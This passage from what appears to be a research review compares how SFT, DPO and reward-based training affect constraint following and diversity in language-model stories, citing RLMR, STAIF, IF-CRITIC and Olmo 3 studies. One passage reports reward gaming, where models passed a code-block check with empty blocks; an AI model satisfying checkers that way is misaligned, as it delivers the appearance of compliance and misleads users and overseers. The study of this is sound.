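| Originality (1 to 5) | 2.45 | 2.53 |

All six models wrote less compliant and less coherent stories when they received the constraints piecemeal, but the size of the loss varied widely. Singh and colleagues combined constraint satisfaction and coherence into one score, much as CS4 does, and found that Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score while Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%.

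A story may be less coherent because it left out an important requirement, so Singh and colleagues looked at the 180 pairs in which both stories met the same share of the requirements. The stories from complete prompts still scored 0.24 points higher on structure, which suggests that a model can meet just as many requirements and still write a less coherent story. The stories from complete prompts no longer led in craft, and those written piece by piece scored 0.36 points higher on originality.

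Three human raters scored 50 of the pairs and also rated the stories from complete prompts higher on structure, by 0.53 points. The judge models gave the piecemeal stories slightly higher scores for originality, but the human raters, if anything, gave them lower ones.

This result may partly explain the decline in CS4, where the model also had to fit requirements into an existing story, GPT-4's draft. A writer who knows from the start that the android will find a room of sleeping children can prepare for that scene instead of patching it in later. A fixed draft needs more patching as constraints are added. Running CS4 without the draft would show how much the draft contributes to the decline.

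However, Singh and colleagues varied how they delivered the requirements but not how many they gave, so their study has no curve to compare with CS4's. It also did not compare models before and after preference training.

### RLMR: penalizing every draft that breaks a constraint

A reward for good writing can favour a draft that ignores the prompt. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. A reward model for writing gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows both rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them. Training on that score alone would push the model toward the second slogan.

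RLMR uses two scorers. The first is a writing reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula to 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts. The second is a constraint checker, an existing language model (Qwen2.5-72B) that turns the prompt into a checklist and checks the draft against each item in turn. A draft passes only if it meets every item.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of drafts for the same prompt, and GRPO compares each draft's reward with the group's average:

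$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of draft $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a draft more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Before this comparison, RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the reward of every draft that broke a constraint. The penalty has to be large enough to bring even the best-written offender below the new average by a margin $\gamma$. Suppose that $v$ of the $G$ drafts broke a constraint, and that the highest writing score among them was $r_{\max}$. The subtraction also lowers the average, by $v\delta/G$, so the condition becomes

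$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{G\,r_{\max}+G\,\gamma-\sum_{i=1}^{G}r_i}{G-v}.$$

For example, if three drafts have writing scores of 8, 7 and 4 and only the first breaks a constraint, the penalty with $\gamma=1$ is $(24+3-19)/2=4$. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5. The best-written draft is now below average, so it counts as a bad example, and training reinforces only the second draft.

The formula recalculates the penalty for every group of drafts. A common alternative is to rescale the writing score and the checker's result to run from 0 to 1, then average the two. But if most drafts in a group break a constraint, a well-written draft that breaks it can still score above the group's average, and training will reinforce that draft.

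Liao and colleagues compared these options on Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench scores writing out of ten. The WriteEval column gives the share of answers that a judge model preferred to the best of six answers by strong models, so its numbers are low. The last two columns give scores on tests of constraint following.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
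| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to CS4. A reward fitted to human preferences improved the writing but made the model worse at following constraints. The answers also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, similar to the overlong stories from CS4's DPO model. Training on constraints alone improved constraint following but made the writing worse. A preference reward can therefore weaken constraint following, and adding a constraint checker can prevent that.

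RLMR raised the IFEval score from 83.36% to 86.65%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the model met every constraint on about 18 more of them. RLMR also beat the fixed average on every test with three other models, except on ComplexBench with an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

Human experts also preferred RLMR's answers, but the size of that preference is unclear. The paper's abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, while its results section reports 45.5% against the writing-only model and 33.5% against the fixed average, with ties counted separately. The abstract may count ties differently, and the two lower win rates are hard to interpret without the share of losses, which the paper shows only in a chart.

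Liao and colleagues did not break down their gains by number of constraints. IFEval has at most three per prompt, and many of the writing tasks are practical, such as a doctor's reply to a patient's letter. The method would probably work poorly with long lists, because it drops any group in which every draft broke a constraint. With 39 constraints, it would drop most groups, even if the model usually met each constraint. The checker also treats a draft that misses one requirement the same as one that misses ten. Liao and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider a partly compliant text as useless as a non-compliant one. That may be true of a slogan with a word limit, but it is doubtful for a story that meets 38 of 39 requirements.

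An all-or-nothing reward can still work when the starting model is strong enough. Kutomanov describes AdvancedIF, a set of expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each. Training with a reward for meeting all the criteria improved Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

### STAIF: separate training for soft and hard constraints

A program can check whether a story has fewer than 500 words, but it can't reliably check whether the tone is encouraging. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on the two kinds of constraint in separate stages, using preferences for soft constraints such as tone and verifiable rewards for hard ones such as length.

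The training data has 31,088 prompts in Chinese and English, with 1 to 29 constraints each and an average of 7.8. These prompts are much closer to CS4's than those in ordinary preference data. About 47% of the constraints are soft.

For the first stage, a strong language model writes one good answer to each prompt and three bad ones, each from an altered version of the prompt. One version leaves out half of the soft constraints, another leaves out all of them, and a third reverses their meaning, so a request for an encouraging tone might become one for a discouraging tone. The good and bad answers therefore differ mainly in whether they meet the soft constraints, which is information that a general preference pair tends to lack.

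The loss is an extension of DPO to several rejected answers. The probability that the good answer $y^+$ beats all three bad ones $y_1^-,y_2^-,y_3^-$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i^-)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward that DPO derives from the language model's own probabilities. Training raises this probability. With a single bad answer, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

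The second stage uses GRPO and rewards the model for the share of hard constraints its answer meets. Unlike RLMR's checker, this reward gives partial credit. A language model wrote the checking programs, and when people inspected the final versions, 96.3% were correct.

Hong and colleagues also trained the same starting models on the same data with ordinary SFT and ordinary DPO. The results below are for Tulu3-8B-SFT and show the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

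| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| SFT | 77.4 | 28.6 | 33 |
| DPO | 78.2 | 32.9 | 32 |
| STAIF | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

The gains on IFEval and IFBench are large. IFBench uses kinds of constraint that differ substantially from those in the training data, so the model learned more than a fixed set of rules. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 69.4% to 87.0% on IFEval and from 24.4% to 44.2% on IFBench.

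CFBench is more relevant to stories because it mixes constraints on content, style and situation with formal ones. On this benchmark, the first model gained only six points, four of which could be gained with SFT alone, and the second model gained seven. The verifiable rewards seem to have helped most with constraints that a program can check, and few of the 39 requirements in a CS4 prompt would be of that kind.

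Separating the two kinds of constraint also mattered less than the paper's emphasis suggests. When Hong and colleagues trained the Qwen model with both stages but used all the constraints in each, it reached 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 87.0% for STAIF. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on constraints, whether or not they were separated. Every result comes from a single training run, so a difference this small could be chance.

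Hong and colleagues trained on long lists of constraints but did not report gains by constraint count. List length might affect the gains, because their reward is an average and each constraint therefore counts for less in a longer list. GRPO partly corrects this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, since averages over longer lists vary less from draft to draft. If the model meets each constraint independently and with the same probability, a constraint in a list of 39 has about 42% of the influence it would have in a list of seven ($\sqrt{7/39}$). The signal thus weakens as the list grows, but it doesn't vanish as it can with an all-or-nothing reward.

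When a program assigns the reward, a model can also satisfy the program without doing what the user wanted. In Vasileva's test, 82% of the answers that passed a requirement to include code blocks contained empty ones. A model trained to write stories with similar rewards might just list every required event at the end. Hong and colleagues found no loss in conversation, mathematics or general knowledge after their training, but they did not test the quality of longer writing.

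### IF-CRITIC: one judgement for each constraint

A third study, *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), directly compares a general preference reward with a constraint reward. For the constraint reward, Wen, Niu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. The model covers the whole list in one pass and explains each verdict before giving it. The reward is the share of constraints met.

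The researchers first tested how well different reward models detect violations. Each test pair had one answer that met every constraint and one that didn't. Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading general reward model, picked the compliant answer in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. IF-CRITIC picked it in 88% to 98%, although the researchers left out pairs it scored equally. This supports the idea that ordinary preference rewards contain only a weak signal about constraints, even when a prompt has few of them.

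Wen and colleagues then trained two models with each reward, using the same 18,500 prompts. A language model had built these prompts by adding constraints from two to five categories to simpler requests. Prompts in a test sample from the same collection had just under five constraints on average. For DPO, the model being trained wrote ten answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected answers. For GRPO, it wrote 32 per prompt.

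One of their tests, Multi-IF, comes closest to measuring gains as constraints increase. It is a three-turn conversation in which the second and third turns each add a requirement while the earlier ones still apply. The table gives the starting scores in percent and the change after training in percentage points.

| Model and training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting score | 76.1 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
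| DPO with general reward | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| DPO with IF-CRITIC | +5.1 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| GRPO with general reward | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GRPO with IF-CRITIC | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting score | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| DPO with general reward | +3.6 | +4.8 | +3.8 |
| DPO with IF-CRITIC | +7.6 | +8.3 | +7.3 |
| GRPO with general reward | +2.4 | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| GRPO with IF-CRITIC | +10.7 | +9.1 | +8.2 |

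The constraint reward beat the general one in every comparison. Its gains also persisted over the three turns. They grew for Qwen, and for Llama under GRPO they declined no faster than the model's starting score.

Multi-IF uses too few constraints for this to be the reverse of CS4's result. Its first turn has fewer than two on average, so even the third has only about three, while CS4's DPO model still had a clear lead at seven. The gain from the general reward doesn't fade over the three turns, at least with DPO. The later turns also come after a longer conversation, which can lower scores by itself.

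The advantage was less consistent on CFBench. With DPO, Qwen met every constraint in 53% of prompts after training with the general reward and 52% after training with IF-CRITIC. With GRPO, the figures were 50% and 59%. A constraint reward may help more when the model keeps writing new answers during training than when it learns from a fixed set of pairs. None of these tests measured the coherence of stories.

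Together with the results for RLMR and STAIF, this makes the preference data a more plausible cause of the shrinking gain in CS4. Models of seven or eight billion parameters improved considerably with both DPO and GRPO once the training signal reflected the constraints. However, the test prompts had only a handful of constraints each, and most of the evidence concerns requirements that a story could meet without changing its plot.

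### Later uses of CS4

None of these studies repeated CS4's before-and-after comparison on a newer model. Singh and colleagues cited CS4 but used their own tasks. The experiments with RLMR, STAIF and IF-CRITIC did not use CS4's prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues did use them, but to test ways of reducing factual errors, not to test preference training. Having a model question and revise its own draft made the wording more varied, while choosing each token by comparing the predictions of the model's later and earlier layers made it less varied.

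Repeating the CS4 study with its prompts on the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 would take 1,500 stories, half as many as the original. The final version has also been trained with verifiable rewards, so the same stories would show whether such rewards help at 39 constraints. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to follow Wen and colleagues' design and train one SFT model twice on prompts with long lists of story constraints, once with a general preference reward and once with a reward for each constraint. They would then compare the two models at all five of CS4's constraint levels.

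## What each training stage adds in quality and removes in diversity

The experiments with constraint rewards mainly concerned compliance and quality. Other researchers have measured how much a model's outputs vary before and after each stage of training. They mostly agree that trained models write better stories than base models, and that the stories are more alike, but disagree about which stage removes the most variety and how much of the lost variety was worth having.

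### Early comparisons of SFT and RLHF

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of two base models on summarization and general instructions. They measured diversity among outputs for the same prompt and across different prompts. For both, they used adjusted n-grams to compare wording, embedding distance to compare topic, and a classifier to estimate whether one output implied or contradicted another.

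The RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than the SFT models, especially prompts very different from those used in training. But their outputs were less diverse, both for the same prompt and across prompts. Kirk and Mediratta illustrate this difference in diversity with short openings. The SFT examples include "Could you help" and "I'm thinking", while the RLHF examples are all close variants of "Please help me".

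This experiment compared RLHF with SFT, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. Neither task involved fiction. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed each step of a controlled training sequence and distinguished how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens from how much its finished outputs differ. SFT and reward-based training affected these two kinds of variety differently. CS4's self-perplexity, which hardly fell after DPO, measures the first kind.

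### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed study by stage, testing 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, three came from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six from RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO. Each version wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and creative writing. The creative writing task used 500 prompts from Reddit's Writing Prompts, so each version wrote 8,000 stories. GPT-4.1 mini compared these stories with the base model's, with each pair presented in both orders.

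The table gives the results for stories. "Different stories" is the Vendi score, the effective number of different outputs among the 16. The RL-Zero row gives the range over its six versions.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Win rate against base | Different stories | Mean embedding distance | Adjusted n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 | 0.540 | 0.23 |
| Think, after SFT | 96.8% | 2.9 | 0.240 | 0.73 |
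| Think, after DPO | 98.0% | 2.6 | 0.205 | 0.83 |
| Think, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.199 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 93.1% | 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.72 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 96.9% | 2.8 | 0.225 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.202 | 0.79 |
| RL-Zero | 49–55% | 6.7–7.0 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.29–0.40 |

Both finished models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of the change in both quality and variety came with SFT. Compared with the SFT models, DPO then reduced the mean distance by 15% in the Think line and 18% in the Instruct line.

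The win rates show little about what DPO and reinforcement learning added to story quality. The base model is so weak that the Think line's SFT version already beat it 96.8% of the time, which left almost no room for the win rate to rise. A direct comparison between the SFT and DPO versions would be more informative, but the study didn't include one.

WildBench scores suggest that the later stages can improve quality with little further loss of diversity. The benchmark consists of difficult requests from real users, and a judge model marks the responses against a checklist. The Instruct line's score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 4.5 after SFT, 5.2 after DPO and 6.1 after the final stage. Its mean embedding distance fell from 0.335 to 0.129 after SFT, and then only to 0.118 over the last two stages.

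RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's but no better written. This shows that reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming or instruction following needn't make a model's stories more alike. Because none of RL-Zero's rewards concerned creative writing, the result leaves open whether reinforcement learning can improve stories without reducing their variety.

Some of the rise in the adjusted n-gram measure may come from the base model repeating itself. The measure counts repetition within a story as well as between stories, and a base model often gets stuck on a phrase when sampled at a low temperature, which makes it pick less likely tokens less often. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the base model's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

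*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a different result for wording. It compares responses of matched length at four stages: the base model, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its own diversity measure, based on how surprising each new response is given the earlier ones, fell at every stage on two sets of prompts. The adjusted n-gram measure and embedding distance also showed a loss of diversity. So whether training makes wording more or less varied may depend on how researchers handle length and repetition.

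A third kind of measure shows a smaller loss of diversity in the stories. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether sentences in the same position in two stories implied or contradicted each other. A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means that contradictions outnumber implications. The scores were 1.16 for the base model, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. By this measure, the stories still differed in the statements they made. But two stories can have the same plot and still contradict each other on small points, such as the colour of a dragon.

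### Why DPO is not always the main cause

On average across all 15 tasks, the two lines lost their diversity at different stages. The next table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's mean embedding distance.

| Line and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
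| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

RL-Zero kept an average of 93% over all tasks.

How much diversity DPO removes depends partly on how much is left when it starts. CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict a program's output, is an extreme example. In the Think line, SFT removed 60% of the base model's diversity on this task and DPO removed another 8%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed only 9% and DPO removed 63%. Studying only one line would therefore give a misleading picture of which stage removes more diversity.

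Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. The Think line's 2.3 million reasoning examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Training on the outputs of two similar models would plausibly make a model's answers more uniform than training on the outputs of many.

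The experiment can't isolate the effect of the Instruct data, because the Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost most of its variety. The −38 in the table is therefore the combined effect of two rounds of SFT. The second round restored a median of 40% of what the first had removed, but only about 12% on stories, where the mean distance rose from 0.240 to 0.276. To measure the effect of the data separately, researchers would have to train the base model directly on the Instruct examples.

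DPO doesn't always reduce variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct line's variety by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. In the Think line, reinforcement learning restored a little variety on most tasks, though not on stories. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had so little variety left by then that its outputs could only become more varied.

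The Think models reason before they answer, but this explains little of the loss of diversity in their stories. Suppressing the reasoning in the finished model raised the mean distance between stories from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. The win rate fell from 97% to 93%.

SFT was the main cause of the diversity loss in stories in both Olmo lines. But Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on narrative generation in which diversity fell most steeply at DPO, and a study of a larger Olmo model also found that DPO played a bigger role.

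### Theme, emotion and style in continued stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human writers with four 32-billion-parameter OLMo models from successive training stages: base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each model received the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a human story and wrote five continuations, which the researchers compared with the author's own ending.

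The stories came from three sources: 3,023 were published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 were written in response to prompts in guided workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The table gives results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
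| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Unevenness of theme measures how much the pace varies within a single story. Li and colleagues turned each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their average. A story scores high if it stays in a dragon's cave for five sentences and then cuts to a funeral, and low if it moves on by the same amount in every sentence. The final model's average distance was slightly larger than the human average (1.167 against 1.133), but its distances varied less, so its stories moved at a steadier pace.

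The second and third rows use embeddings designed to represent style independently of content. Before fine-tuning, the model's style varied six times as much across stories as the human authors' did. After SFT it varied slightly less than theirs, and after DPO about half as much. The model's average style also moved further from the human average. Comparing one model's variance with that of many authors is somewhat unfair, because a single human author asked to finish 3,023 stories would probably also vary less than the original authors did.

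The variance among a model's five continuations of the same opening is a better test of per-prompt diversity. It fell to 0.83 of the base model's value after SFT and to around 0.4 after DPO and reinforcement learning. By this measure, DPO removed more variety than SFT, the reverse of what Karouzos and colleagues found.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Olmo 3 study compared the meaning of whole stories by a small model, while this one compared the style of continuations by a larger model. An opening that fixes the characters and subject leaves less room for the content to differ. SFT may mainly narrow what a model writes about and DPO the voice it uses, but nobody has measured both on the same stories. The step from base to SFT is also hard to interpret in the 32-billion-parameter study, because the base model received the raw opening while the others received it in a chat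 format with an instruction to continue.

#### Emotion

To measure emotion, Li and colleagues used a classifier that gives each sentence one of 28 labels, then grouped the labels. These are the approximate shares of sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations:

| Emotion | Human | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

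The base model wrote melodrama, and the final model wrote stories with too little tension. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after SFT, so training did not weaken every emotion.

Li and colleagues reject the interpretation that preference training has the effect of good editing, cutting excess emotion and smoothing erratic prose. They write that the final model is further from the human level of each emotion than the base model was, and that the trained models differ most from the professionally edited *New Yorker* stories.

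The paper's own figures contradict the first reason. The base model's share of conflict was 27 percentage points above the human share, and the final model's was about 13 points below it, so training overshot but still brought the model closer to the human authors. The final model was also closer on surprise and curiosity, and both models were 16 points off on neutral sentences.

Results from other model families weaken the claim further. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in the human endings was about 41%. Between the base and instruction-trained versions, this share fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma 3 12B. Those models were slightly to moderately below the human level after training, whereas OLMo fell to about 20%. Training made the endings less emotionally intense in every family, but the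 severe loss of intensity may be particular to OLMo.

The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on the base model. The final model wrote in almost the same style whichever source the opening came from. The largest style difference between any two of the three human sources was 0.61, on the same scale as the distances from human style, compared with 0.01 for the final model's continuations. The gap between sources in the share of conflict, surprise and curiosity also shrank, from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3. A literary story and an amateur one would therefore get similar endings, which is a loss of across-prompt diversity.

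No readers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people find the flatter stories duller.

### Stories by people and by ten models

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared plots more directly. They collected 44 prompts from the Writing Prompts forum with two human stories for each. The stories had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. Both stories for a prompt appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so the first was unlikely to have influenced the second. Ten models then each wrote two stories for each prompt.

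The basic comparison used three stories written for the same prompt. A judge read one as a reference and decided which of the other two had the more similar narrative. If a story's source made no difference, the judge would choose each of the two half the time. Two people judged each of 100 comparisons and agreed on 86%.

To cover all 53,240 comparisons, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of those summaries. This method matched the human judgements 82% of the time. Comparing summaries should be less sensitive to wording than comparing embeddings of whole stories.

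For most models, the method rated a model's story as closer to another story by the same model than to one by anyone else 80% to 90% of the time. It rated a human story as closer to the other human story only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

This can happen if model stories lie near the middle of the range of human ones. If four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a story at the centre is 0.71 from each of them, while they are at least 1 from each other. A model that always wrote the central story would produce work fairly similar to each human story, but with no variety. D K and Hatzel describe the largest models in roughly this way, as writing a "mean" generic narrative.

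Stories by different models also resembled one another. When the method compared a story by one model with a human story and a story by another model, it classified the human story as closer in only 9% to 17% of cases. Models from several companies varied less from one another than people who answered the same prompt. This partly answers the objection that one model can't be expected to vary as much as many authors.

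The ten models included the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The SFT version's stories were the least alike of any model's, with a self-similarity of 62.6%. DPO and reinforcement learning raised self-similarity. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Some of the variety that the base model showed in the other studies may therefore have come from texts that barely qualified as stories.

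#### Temperature and the blame for DPO

The same study suggests that the split between SFT and DPO depends on the sampling temperature. When D K and Hatzel raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the SFT model's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while that of the DPO and final models hardly changed.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. When they ran the base model at its recommended settings, its stories had a Vendi score of 7.9, compared with 6.9 in the main experiment, so the lower temperature slightly understated the total loss of diversity.

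They did not repeat the check for the later stages. If the SFT model regains variety at a higher temperature and the DPO model doesn't, SFT would account for less of the loss and DPO for more in a comparison at 1.0. A writer could then recover some of the variety SFT removed by raising the temperature, but would have much more trouble recovering what DPO removed. SFT would still probably account for a large part of the loss in stories, since the gap between the base and SFT models at 0.6 was so wide.

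### Variety among acceptable outputs

A base model will score high on diversity if it answers a request for a story with a list of writing prompts, a half-finished scene and a page of song lyrics. Writers lose nothing when training removes that kind of variety, so it is fairer to measure diversity only among outputs that someone could use.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the mean embedding distance among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. If training only removed mistakes, only the first distance would fall. If it also made the correct outputs more alike, both would fall.

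IFEval is the most relevant of the six because its prompts contain checkable constraints.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Outputs that met the constraints | Distance, all outputs | Distance, compliant outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45% | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| Think, final | 79% | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| Instruct, final | 82% | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 60% | 0.397 | 0.371 |

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83.4% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only outputs that met the constraints. The averages in the table imply higher figures, 95% for Think (where the distance fell by 0.153 among all outputs and 0.146 among compliant ones) and 91% for Instruct. In each case, removing non-compliant outputs explains little of the loss on this task.

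The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Programs can fail in many ways, so a model that stops writing broken ones loses a lot of unwanted variety. An answer that breaks a formatting rule may otherwise be as sensible as one that follows it, which could explain why the compliant answers on IFEval were about as varied as the rest.

The last row of the table is relevant to the earlier question of whether rewards for constraints are a better training signal. RL-Zero with instruction-following rewards met the constraints 15 percentage points more often than the base model, and its compliant outputs became more varied. But its stories didn't improve, and it still complied far less often than the Think and Instruct models.

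#### When preference training yields more distinct outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the important measure is "effective semantic diversity", the number of different outputs of acceptable quality a model gives. By this measure, they found preference-trained models more diverse than SFT and base models.

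Their clearest evidence comes from programming. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specified only a program's input, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on all the test inputs. The score was

$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}.$$

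Models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above SFT models. For DPO alone, the advantage over SFT was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-trained models had more duplicates among their valid programs than the SFT models did, but still scored higher overall because they produced so many more valid programs.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Two versions of a model, one from before preference training and one from after, each write 16 stories about a dragon. The earlier version writes three acceptable stories, each with a different plot. The later version writes 15 acceptable stories, but 11 share one plot and the other four each have their own.

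| Version | Acceptable stories | Different acceptable plots | Pairs of acceptable stories with different plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3 of 16 | 3 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| After preference training | 15 of 16 | 5 | 50 of 105 (48%) |

The number of usable plots rises from three to five, as in the programming results. The chance that two usable stories differ falls by half, as on IFEval. A writer who reads all 16 stories gets more ideas from the second version, but two writers who each take one usable story from it will probably get the same plot.

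#### The result for stories

Stories can't be run like programs, so Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge them. It rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair's score was

$$d(y_1,y_2)=V(y_1)\times V(y_2)\times\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(y_1,y_2)\big),$$

where $V$ is quality and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is similarity. There is no cut-off for quality. Instead, a pair scores high only if both stories are good and they differ from each other.

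The models wrote 32 stories for each of 100 prompts from the Writing Prompts collection. The table shows one model family, Tulu 3, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are multiplied by 100 and are for prompts without examples.

| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

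SFT doubled the effective diversity because the stories became much better and only slightly more alike. DPO raised quality by half but also halved the difference between stories, so effective diversity stayed roughly the same.

The paper's statistical summary reports that DPO has a large advantage over SFT in effective diversity for stories, but its published scores don't show one. The scores cover four pairs of SFT and DPO models, each tested with three kinds of prompt. On these scores, DPO made stories better but more alike. Average effective diversity was 16.9 for both the SFT and the DPO models, and each scored higher in six of the 12 comparisons. It is unclear why the summary and the scores differ.

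Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models have also been through preference training, but they had lower effective diversity than their base models in all six comparisons. The judge rated many of their stories low in quality, so a lack of variety wasn't the only problem.

The formula also weights quality heavily, because it multiplies the ratings of both stories. If the average rating rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the product of two ratings rises ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.81. Effective diversity would then triple even if the stories became only a third as different as before. A judge that overrates AI prose, like the one Tutone and colleagues tested, would therefore also overstate the effective diversity of trained models.

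#### How many drafts a writer can read

The number of drafts also affects which version gives a writer more usable plots. Suppose that in the dragon example, the earlier version keeps producing a new usable plot in three of every 16 drafts, while the later version can produce only five in total. The later version is ahead at 16 drafts, but the earlier one overtakes it at about 27 and has 30 usable plots after 160. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover between base and trained models in mathematics.

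But the writer would have to find those 30 stories among 130 bad ones, and a long list of constraints makes the search harder. If only one draft in a hundred from the earlier version met every requirement, five usable plots would take about 500 drafts. The later version would also comply less often with such a list, and its lead would depend on how much less. Shypula and colleagues did not test prompts with long lists of constraints, and the IFEval prompts have at most three, so neither study shows which version would give a writer more choice under 39 constraints.

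## Why preference training narrows what a model writes

Some of the lost variety follows from the goal of preference training, so a model would lose it even if training worked perfectly. The rest comes from the judgements developers train on, the difficulty of training a network to reach that goal, and the chat format models learn during SFT.

### Odds between two stories

Ideal preference training multiplies the reference model's odds between two stories $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt by $\exp((r_a-r_b)/\beta)$. If the stories are equally good, their rewards are the same, so this factor is 1 and training leaves their odds unchanged. Suppose the reference model writes a lighthouse story four times as often as an equally good story about a submarine. The ideal trained model also writes the lighthouse story four times as often, whatever the value of $\beta$.

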